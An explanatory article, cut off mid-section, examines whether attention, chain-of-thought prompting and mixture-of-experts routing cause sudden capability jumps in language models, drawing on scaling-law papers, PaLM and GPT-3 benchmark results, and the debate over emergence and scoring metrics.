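# Sudden capability jumps from attention, chain-of-thought prompting and mixture-of-experts routing

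## What counts as a sudden jump, and what the three innovations change

Attention, chain-of-thought prompting and mixture-of-experts routing are three techniques behind current large language models, the neural networks that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Attention lets a network combine information from different places in a text. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Mixture-of-experts routing sends each piece of text through a small part of a large network. All three have a reputation for making AI systems abruptly better at something. That reputation could come from the techniques themselves, the size of the models that used them, other changes developers made at the same time, or how researchers scored the results.

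A jump is a gain that looks abrupt against the trend before it. The word leaves open whether the gain is real.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, these numbers start random and nobody sets them by hand. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and certainty about the right token gives zero.

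Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common approximation, also used in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Plot loss against compute for a series of models and the points tend to fall on a smooth scaling curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives its basic form as

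$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes and $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest shrinks. If both axes are logarithmic, so that each step along them is a multiplication, the loss above the floor makes a nearly straight line. The slope is shallow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The line is a fit to a particular range of models, and different experimental set-ups have different slopes.

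Scores on individual tasks move much less evenly than loss does, and most claims of a jump concern task scores.

### Attention

Before the Transformer, the standard network for text was the recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads text one token at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size, so anything it retains about the first token has to survive every later update. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which has no recurrence and lets every position draw directly on every other position.

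For each token the network computes three vectors, that is, lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Learned matrices produce all three from the token's current representation. To update one token, the network multiplies that token's query with the key of each token in the text, which gives one score per token, high where query and key match. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. For all tokens at once:

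$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by its square root because they suspected that long vectors give large scores, which push softmax into a region where training makes hardly any progress.

In this example with invented numbers, the network updates "herself" in the text "Anna hurt herself", where each word is one token. The query of "herself" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The keys are (1, 1, 2, 0) for "Anna", (0, 3, 0, 1) for "hurt" and (1, 0, 0, 2) for "herself". Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding up the results gives scores of 4, 0 and 2. The keys have four entries, so the network divides the scores by the square root of four and gets 2, 0 and 1. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the values are the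 single numbers 6, 1 and 2, the output is 0.67 × 6 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.24 × 2, or about 4.6. Two thirds of the weight goes to "Anna", though no programmer wrote a rule about reflexive pronouns. A different sentence would have different keys and therefore different weights.

A model that predicts the next token must not use tokens that come later. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the attention scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. They also ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own learned matrices.

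Self-attention connects any two positions in a constant number of sequential operations, while a recurrent layer needs as many as there are tokens. However, the number of query-key pairs grows with the square of the text's length. Besides its effect on the model's memory of earlier tokens, the shorter sequence of operations lets hardware process all positions of a training text in parallel. Attention could therefore help by making the model learn more from the same amount of training, or by letting developers do more training in the same time.

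Attention also predates the Transformer, though earlier systems mostly used it alongside a recurrent network. The 2017 Transformer combined attention with a feed-forward layer after it that processes each position separately, shortcut connections around each layer, and an added signal for word order. Comparing a Transformer with an LSTM therefore tests all of these components together rather than attention alone.

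### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) changed the prompt, the text that a user gives to the model, and left the network as it was. An ordinary few-shot prompt contains a few solved problems, each a question followed by its answer, and then the new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues added the intermediate steps to each solved problem.

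The illustration in the chain-of-thought paper is a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt first shows a solved problem about tennis balls. When that example gives only the final answer, the model answers 27, which is wrong. When the example includes the working, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an intermediate result such as the 3 is available as text, and the network doesn't have to get from question to answer in a single pass. A longer chain also means more passes, and so more computation, on harder problems. The parameters are the same with or without the chain, which makes this the easiest of the three innovations to switch on and off. Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote their examples by hand, but an instruction to think step by step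 can have a similar effect. Developers have since trained models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without any such prompt, and these are usually called reasoning models.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wanted more parameters without a matching rise in computation. They put a layer of many small sub-networks, the experts, between the layers of an LSTM, together with a gating network that chose a few experts for each token. In current models the experts take the place of the Transformer's feed-forward layer, and the gating network usually goes by the name of router. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) writes the output for a token with representation *h* as

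$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(s(h))} g_i(h)\,E_i(h)$$

The router gives each expert $E_i$ a score $s_i$, selects the *k* experts with the highest scores, and sums their outputs using softmax weights $g_i$.

Suppose a layer has four experts and the router picks the top two (*k* = 2) for each token. If the router's scores for one token are 1, 3, 0.5 and 2, it picks experts two and four. Softmax over their scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two experts are not used for this token. If each expert has 10 million parameters and the rest of the network has 20 million, the model has 60 million parameters in total and 40 million active for any token. Raising the number of experts to 16 increases the total to 180 million, but the active count stays at 40 million and the computation per token stays roughly the same. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes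 a model with eight experts per layer, two of them used for each token. It has 13 billion active parameters per token, but its memory use depends on the total of 47 billion.

Without a correction, the router tends to keep selecting the same few experts, because the experts it picks get more training and then earn higher scores. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use. They also noted that choosing the top *k* experts creates "theoretically scary discontinuities", since a tiny change in a score can swap one expert for another, but they had not seen this cause problems. Such a discontinuity inside a layer is not evidence that the model's capabilities jump suddenly.

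The two parameter counts make it hard to choose the size of a dense model to compare with the 180-million-parameter model. A dense model with 40 million parameters is a far weaker baseline than one with 180 million.

### Where a jump can appear

On a plot across model size, each point is a separate model, and the jump lies between one size and the next. Size can be measured in several ways. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey of such jumps, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) mostly use training compute but caution that no single measure captures scale. DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but took similar compute to train, and mixture-of-experts models have more parameters than dense models for the same compute. A threshold, the value below which a system cannot do a task and above which it can, may therefore change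 with the measure of size. It can also change with the quality of the training data.

Within a single training run, model size stays fixed and ability is plotted against the amount of training so far. An ability may appear within a short stretch of the run, but a researcher who tests only the finished model won't see how suddenly it appeared. Most people see AI progress over calendar time, which is the weakest axis for assigning causes because compute, data, architecture and tuning all change between releases.

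A jump can also be a difference in capability between two methods. Chain-of-thought prompting allows the cleanest comparison because researchers can test the same model with two prompts. Attention and mixture-of-experts routing change the network, so researchers have to train two models and decide what to keep the same between them.

Wei, Tay and colleagues call a technique itself emergent if it brings no benefit, or does harm, until the model is large enough. This definition combines the axes because it describes how the gap between two methods changes with model size.

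### The shapes of a gain, and its price in compute

Ten points on a mathematics exam and ten points on a trivia quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. To make such gains comparable, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express them in terms of training compute. They add a technique to a model trained with compute C, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, if a model trained with 100 units of compute scores 40, the technique raises its score to 50, and a model without the technique needs 1,000 units to score 50, the gain is 10.

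The table gives invented scores for an old method and for three kinds of new one.

| Training compute | Old method | Constant gain | Growing gain | Threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 75 |

With compute on a logarithmic axis, the constant gain is a line parallel to the old method's line. This gain is a factor of 10 at every level of compute and is usually called scale-invariant. The growing gain, called scale-dependent, starts at the same point as the old method and diverges from it, rising from a factor of 1 at one unit of compute to 10 at a hundred units and 100 at ten thousand. The threshold is a flat line along the bottom that then rises abruptly.

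Only the threshold column has a visible break, and even that may not be a sudden jump. The example has no model between 100 and 1,000 units, so a steep but continuous climb in that interval would produce the same five points.

The smoother columns can also produce an apparent jump. If a laboratory releases a model with the old method at 100 units of compute, then a successor with the growing-gain method at 1,000, the public sees the score rise from 40 to 65. When a method's gain depends on scale, there is no single correct way to divide the increase between the method and compute. Here, raising compute first would add 10 points, and changing the method would then add 15, while reversing the order would give 10 points to the method and 15 to compute.

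Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, deal with this by treating the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) to match the old method at C. Their definition starts from the old method's budget, whereas Davidson and colleagues start from the new one's. The two definitions agree when the gain is constant but differ in the growing-gain column. At 1,000 units, Gundlach's definition gives a gain of 10, because the new method reaches the old method's score of 50 with 100 units. Davidson's gives about 32, because the old method would need about 32,000 units to reach the new method's score of 65.

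The choice of reference matters even more. If developers adopt the growing-gain method once and then only add compute, their gain over the old method keeps rising, while their gain over the method they already use stays at 1. Gundlach and colleagues make this point about estimates of progress over decades.

The measure has other limits, most of which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra training tends to help on many tasks, while a technique often helps on a few. The figure holds for one family of models, and Davidson and colleagues calculate it at the scale used in the paper that introduced the technique. It covers only training, so the extra compute that chain-of-thought prompting uses to produce longer answers must be counted separately. If no amount of compute would bring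 the old method up to the new score, the ratio is undefined.

### Two definitions of emergence

Much of the argument about jumps uses the word "emergence", which has at least two meanings in this literature. Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays near random up to some critical scale, then rises well above random.

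CSET observes that the short definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although both are central to the paper's claims. Taken literally, the definition would also include abilities that grow gradually. For example, a professional basketball player has abilities they lacked at age five, but they developed all of them through small improvements.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take the word "emergence" from complexity science and set a stricter condition for using it. They require "at minimum the identification of relevant coarse-grained variables", meaning a few quantities that summarise a system well enough to predict its behaviour without the microscopic detail. Pressure and total mass do this for a fluid, so there is no need to track every molecule. In a network that adds numbers, a coarse-grained variable might be an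 internal signal for the digit to carry, if that signal were enough to predict the network's answers without looking at individual weights.

They list five conditions for emergence, at least some of which should hold: a new internal organisation that comes with scale, a rapid transition, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the reuse of abilities across tasks. Only the second concerns speed, so emergence need not be abrupt. Nor is an abrupt change enough. A computer program missing its final loop may start working as soon as someone adds the loop, but they would not call that emergence. They are especially wary of claiming emergence in language models because training adjusts every parameter towards a target. Good behaviour may simply be the result of that training, so evidence from outside the network cannot establish whether an ability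 is emergent.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, side with the stricter view and conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. That seems right for the word as physicists use it, but it does not settle the narrower question about jumps. A threshold in what a model can do would matter to anyone forecasting the next model, whether or not the network had reorganised internally in the sense Krakauer and colleagues mean.

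### Checks on a claimed jump

The easiest way to check a sudden jump is to score the same outputs with another metric. Wei, Tay and colleagues themselves warn that exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, can make a series of small improvements look like emergence. A continuous metric, which changes gradually with the model's output probabilities, can reveal progress that exact matching hides. Researchers disagree about how many of the reported jumps exact-match scoring explains.

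More test data also helps, because a small test can miss a low success rate. A model that solves one problem in 200 will score zero on a 100-problem test about six times in ten, and on a plot it will look like a model with no ability. On 10,000 problems it should get about 50 right.

Chance in training can also affect the results. Parameters start out random, so two runs of the same recipe can produce different results. If each model size is trained only once, a lucky run at the large size and an unlucky one at the small size can produce a jump that might shrink or shift with repeated runs.

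The baseline needs as much care as the innovation. If a team tunes only its new method, the measured gain includes the effect of the tuning. Gundlach and colleagues used a matched procedure to tune the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) for their LSTMs and Transformers. They also tried one-layer and two-layer LSTMs and used the better version as the baseline. For chain-of-thought prompting, the fair baseline is a prompt with the same solved problems but without the reasoning steps.

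A known mechanism is the hardest to supply. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggest, as one candidate, that a task requiring a certain number of sequential computations may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers. With an argument like that, researchers know where to look for the threshold before they plot any scores, and what to vary, such as the number of steps in the task. Berti and colleagues would also look inside the network to check whether a small circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the behaviour can be predicted from the circuit alone.

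## Chain-of-thought prompting tested across model sizes

Testing models of several sizes with and without chain-of-thought prompting shows whether its benefit grows with scale. Wei, Wang and colleagues ran such tests in January 2022, and their results are much of the reason the technique has a reputation for suddenly starting to work in large models.

### The original experiments

Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote out the reasoning for eight solved word problems and placed the same eight before every question on four arithmetic benchmarks. They used four separate examples for a fifth benchmark, which is multiple choice. They compared this method with an ordinary few-shot prompt. They tested GPT-3 in four sizes, LaMDA in five, PaLM in three, and UL2 and Codex in one each, without training any of the models further.

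GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school math problems, had the lowest baseline scores of the benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Chain of thought | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
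| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |

Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting "does not positively impact performance for small models" and improves it only in models of around 100 billion parameters. The smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought, which often led to worse results than no chain at all.

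The apparent jump in the GPT-3 rows, from 2.4% to 46.9%, is between two models that differ 26-fold in parameter count, and Wei, Wang and colleagues tested no GPT-3 model of a size between them. They did test a middle size of PaLM. PaLM's chain-of-thought score rises by 26 points from 8 to 62 billion parameters, nearly an eightfold increase in size, and by 27 points from 62 to 540 billion, nearly ninefold. With size on a logarithmic axis, the three scores lie almost exactly on a straight line. Three scores can't rule out a break somewhere between them, and the line has to flatten below 8 billion because a score can't be negative. Still, the PaLM scores can be explained without a sudden change near 100 billion parameters.

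### One step and many steps

The prompt's benefit depended heavily on how many steps a problem took. MAWPS, another of the benchmarks, has a subset called SingleOp whose problems need one operation, and a subset called MultiArith whose problems need several. These are PaLM's scores on each:

| PaLM parameters | SingleOp, answer only | SingleOp, chain of thought | MultiArith, answer only | MultiArith, chain of thought |
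|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion | 41.8 | 46.6 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| 62 billion | 87.9 | 85.6 | 7.3 | 73.7 |
| 540 billion | 94.1 | 94.1 | 42.2 | 94.7 |

At 62 billion parameters, PaLM solved almost nine in ten of the single-operation problems but only 7% of those with several operations. When it wrote out its steps, it solved 74% of the multi-operation problems. It seems that the model could already do the individual operations but couldn't combine them in one pass.

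The answer-only scores on MultiArith have a jump of their own, from 7% to 42% between the two larger models. With a chain of thought, the biggest rise comes one size earlier. On this task, then, the prompt did not create an ability that scale would never have produced. It brought the rise forward to a smaller model. (A MultiArith answer counts only if every step is right, which also makes such curves steeper.)

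An artificial task shows the same dependence on steps more cleanly. The model has to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Answer-only scores for two-word names stayed below 8% at all three PaLM sizes, while chain-of-thought scores were about 18%, 85% and 99%, from the smallest model to the largest. Wei, Wang and colleagues then kept the two-word examples in the prompt and tested longer names. The 62-billion model fell to 60% on three words and 13% on four, while the 540-billion model scored 95% and 63%. The apparent threshold is therefore at or below 62 billion parameters for two-word names and well above that for four-word names.

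Wei, Wang and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to find out what the 540-billion-parameter version did better. The smaller model had misunderstood the question in 20 of them and left out a step in 18, and the other seven had assorted faults such as repetition. The larger model corrected a substantial share of all three groups. One problem described a $40 grocery bill with a 25% fee, $3 for delivery and a $4 tip. The smaller model left out the tip and answered $53, while the larger one correctly answered $57. The sample is small, but the range of corrected errors suggests that the improvement did not come from a single skill that appears at a certain size. Wei, Wang and colleagues also suspected that several abilities were involved, including arithmetic, understanding the question and staying on topic.

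### What the written steps contribute

Besides demonstrating reasoning, worked examples in a prompt show the model equations, lead it to produce more tokens, and may help it retrieve relevant knowledge. Wei, Wang and colleagues used three altered prompts to test whether these other effects explain the gains from chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 6.5% when the examples gave only answers and 14.3% when they included the full chain of thought.

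When the examples contained only an equation before the answer, the score on GSM8K was 5.4%, so the equation alone can't account for the gain there. On SVAMP, a benchmark of simpler word problems, the equation accounts for most of the gain. The score was 29.5% with answers only, 35.1% with equations and 36.7% with the full chain. Wei, Wang and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation in one step. In one question, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. When prompted for an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points and also adds incorrectly. With a chain of thought, it calculated 5 points for the second period and a total of 9.

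The second altered prompt replaced the equation with a row of dots of the same length. This gave the model extra passes through the network but nowhere to record a result, and it scored 6.4%. Extra computation alone did not help, at least in a model that had not been trained to use the dots. The test is limited because a full chain in sentences is usually longer than the equation, so it would give the model more passes than the dots did.

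In the last variant, the reasoning came after the answer. The prompt's worked examples still showed how to do the arithmetic, but the model had to answer before writing any steps. It scored 6.1% on arithmetic and zero on the letter task, where it had scored 77.5% with the steps first. Writing out the steps helped only when the model could read them before answering, so the examples were not simply reminding it of relevant knowledge.

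The wording of the steps mattered less, but it still affected scores. LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with versions of the eight examples written by two other researchers, and 11.1% with a deliberately terse version. Other tasks were more sensitive to wording. When the team tried to get models to reverse a list of five items, two members could not write a chain of thought that worked, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. Without the third member's attempt, the team would have recorded the ability as missing.

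### Scratchpads and a prompt without examples

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had already trained models to write out intermediate results in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. They fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums with up to eight digits. Beyond a critical size, models with a scratchpad could do these sums, while models without one failed even at a billion parameters. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the scratchpad models improved gradually with size instead of suddenly.

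Scratchpads also helped with harder tasks, but less reliably. When a 137-billion-parameter model was shown four examples of evaluating polynomials, using a scratchpad raised its score from 8.8% to 20.1%. Its score for predicting the output of short synthetic Python programs rose from 11% to 26.5%, but only after Nye and colleagues relaxed the scoring. The model kept using a different variable name for its final result, so it would have scored roughly zero under the original rule. On programs written by people, with only 374 tasks to train on, the model did worse with a scratchpad (5%) than with direct prediction (10%).

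Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the examples altogether. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer out of the text. They mostly used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its scores were:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
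|---|---:|---:|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

One sentence gave most of the benefit of eight worked examples, so the examples can't have been teaching the model how to do arithmetic. The model could already write worked solutions but didn't when asked for the answer. The wording of the sentence also mattered. On MultiArith, adding "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, both close to the score for the question alone. Shortening the original sentence to "Let's think" gave 57.5%.

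Part of the gain on some tasks came from a poor baseline. Kojima and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4% on a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not flipped it. When they used the plain phrase "The answer is" to draw out the final answer, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 87.8%. The gain shrank by more than half, mainly because the baseline did better. The same change in phrasing hardly affected the MultiArith result.

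BIG-Bench Hard tested a broader set of 23 tasks, which Suzgun and colleagues (2022) chose from the more than 200 in BIG-Bench. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they excluded any task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. GPT-3 and PaLM both scored below the average rater when they had to answer directly. Because this selection leaves plenty of room for a better prompt to raise scores, a gain on BIG-Bench Hard will probably overstate the gain on tasks in general.

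For at least one of these 23 tasks, Date Understanding, chain-of-thought prompting steepened a curve that was already rising. In the results of Wei, Wang and colleagues, PaLM's answer-only scores on it climbed from 12.9% to 29.8% to 49.0% across the three sizes, and its chain-of-thought scores from 13.1% to 44.7% to 65.3%. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a more difficult successor, adds that many of the original tasks need few reasoning steps and that some have shortcuts. In one task about geometric shapes, three line-drawing commands always mean a triangle, so a model can score better without reasoning better.

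### Was 100 billion parameters a threshold?

The size threshold was approximate from the start. In the results of Wei, Wang and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting tripled the GSM8K score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, bringing it to twice that of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. An appendix to the same paper gives a different limit: the prompting hurts most models smaller than 10 billion parameters. But it raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's accuracy from 55% to 75% in judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

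The emergent-abilities survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues includes a catalogue of abilities with the smallest scale at which each had appeared. Several entries involve written steps:

| Technique and task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Scratchpad, eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chain of thought, StrategyQA | PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
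| Chain of thought, maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| "Let's think step by step" | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Scratchpads worked at 40 million parameters, 1,700 times fewer than chain-of-thought prompting needed on word problems. This does not fit Berti and colleagues' inclusion of scratchpads among the techniques that help only above 100 billion parameters. The comparison is uneven, since Nye and colleagues trained their models on a single procedure with 100,000 examples, whereas the larger models had to pick up the format from a prompt and handle problems in everyday language. But it does separate two abilities that the 100-billion figure combines. A very small network can benefit from writing down intermediate results, but in 2022 it took a much bigger model to understand a new word problem well enough to write down the right ones without training for that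 purpose.

Wei, Wang and colleagues also used an external calculator to redo the arithmetic in the models' chains of thought. For the 20-billion-parameter UL2, this raised the chain-of-thought score on MAWPS from 19.1% to 42.7%, compared with 16.6% when the model was prompted for answers only. On SVAMP, the chain-of-thought score rose from 12.5% to 28.3%. Bad arithmetic therefore accounted for much of the apparent inability to reason at 20 billion parameters. The calculator was not enough for the harder problems in GSM8K, where the score rose only from 4.4% to 6.9%.

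Training also affected the results of models of the same size. Kojima and colleagues gave the same eight worked examples to three versions of GPT-3, all apparently with 175 billion parameters. On MultiArith, the original scored 44.3%, an early instruction-tuned version 36.8%, and text-davinci-002 93.0%. The last two differ in their fine-tuning data, but OpenAI had published few details, so outsiders could not tell which change was responsible. Wei, Tay and colleagues found a similar pattern across model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed close to it. They suggest that PaLM's advantage came from better data, including more code and more languages, and some differences in architecture.

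The threshold also depends on the prompt. With eight worked examples, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. With "Let's think step by step", the same model's score rose from 7.0% to only 10.5%, while the 540-billion-parameter model's rose from 12.5% to 43.0%. A researcher who had tried only the one-sentence prompt would have put the threshold above 62 billion parameters.

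Wei, Tay and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears "is not an immutable property of the ability". They gave the example of instruction following. The first study found that training on instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

Berti and colleagues describe a later analysis, published by Sun and Wang in 2025, that covers far more models. It examines two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, on twelve benchmarks that include GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. Scores changed with size on every benchmark, but none showed a sharp transition at any particular size. This is good evidence against a universal threshold but weaker evidence against thresholds in individual model families, because pooling thousands of models with different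 training would blur jumps that occur at different sizes.

It is still true that within each 2022 model family, larger models gained more on arithmetic from chain-of-thought prompting. The 100-billion-parameter figure described those models, given their training and the prompts people had tried.

### The Word-in-Context case

The opposite mistake is to blame a model's design for a failure that more scale would have fixed. On Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing with a single example in the prompt, even at 175 billion parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues recount that GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture, which reads only from left to right, or the training objective, which is to predict the next token. They proposed training a model of similar size that could read in both directions.

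Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, also failed, with around 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. PaLM succeeded with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute, though it was still a left-to-right model and had none of the major changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. The significant improvement came between the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter version, so scale is the most likely cause.

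The developers' idea may still have been a good one. PaLM's success shows that the architecture didn't make the task impossible, but it doesn't test whether a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size could have solved it with much less compute. When performance stays flat up to the largest model anyone has trained, we can't tell whether the task is impossible for that design or needs another tenfold increase in scale.

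### Where the prompt helps, and what it is worth

Most of the large gains so far have been on arithmetic and symbol manipulation. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) confirmed this pattern with a meta-analysis of published results and new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting helped substantially with mathematics and logic, and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it barely changed accuracy unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Even on symbolic problems, it did worse than giving the problem to a dedicated solver program.

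In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of commonsense questions, only from 78.1% to 79.9%, and it lowered the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's score from 79.5% to 73.5%. Kojima and colleagues saw models reason sensibly on these questions but then fail to choose between several plausible options, which the benchmark counts as an error.

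Davidson and colleagues reviewed many techniques that developers can apply to a finished model, including prompting methods. They estimate that matching the gains from most of these techniques, on the benchmarks they help with, would take more than five times the training compute, and for some more than twenty times. They based these estimates on other people's results and ran no experiments of their own.

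The PaLM scores give a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from chain-of-thought prompting. With the prompt, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% on GSM8K, well above the 540-billion-parameter model's 17.9% without it. The larger model took 8.6 times as much compute to train, so the gain at 62 billion parameters is more than 8.6, but measuring it more exactly would require a bigger PaLM. On MAWPS, the smaller model with the prompt scored 80.3% and the larger one without it scored 79.2%, which puts the gain at about 9. But the prompt slightly lowered the 62-billion-parameter model's score on SVAMP and the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, so the gain is below 1 in both cases. The gain therefore depends on scale and also strongly on the task.

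Chain-of-thought prompting helps newer models less, for two reasons. First, they already score near the maximum on the original benchmarks. Berti and colleagues cite a score of 96.4% on GSM8K for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which leaves fewer than four points for any prompt to add. Second, reasoning models write out steps without being asked, so removing "Let's think step by step" from the prompt no longer tests them without a chain of thought.

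Tests of GPT-4 already showed signs of this. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) added the sentence to questions that asked for a numerical judgement of a social situation. GPT-4 only sometimes wrote out steps first. At other times it gave no reasoning, or gave its score before its reasons, an order that had not helped LaMDA. A firmer instruction made it write the reasons first, but its judgements still matched people's less well than without any such prompt. Social judgements are a poor fit for the technique in any model, so this result reflects the task more than it reflects GPT-4. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) also found no overall gain for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 on a set of abstract puzzles. That result is harder to attribute to the task, because the puzzles look like problems that written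 steps should help with.

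## The same outputs scored by different metrics

Chain-of-thought prompting built its reputation on GSM8K scores, which measure only whether each final answer is right or wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this kind of scoring can produce a jump by itself. They tested this by scoring the same model outputs with different metrics.

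### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Suppose the loss per token on some task falls smoothly as the models in a family get larger. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law, where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Because loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of getting one token right is

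$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

Exact match gives credit only if all *L* tokens of an answer are right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. These are the values for an answer of ten tokens:

| Loss per token | Probability *p* of a right token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
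|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.3 |

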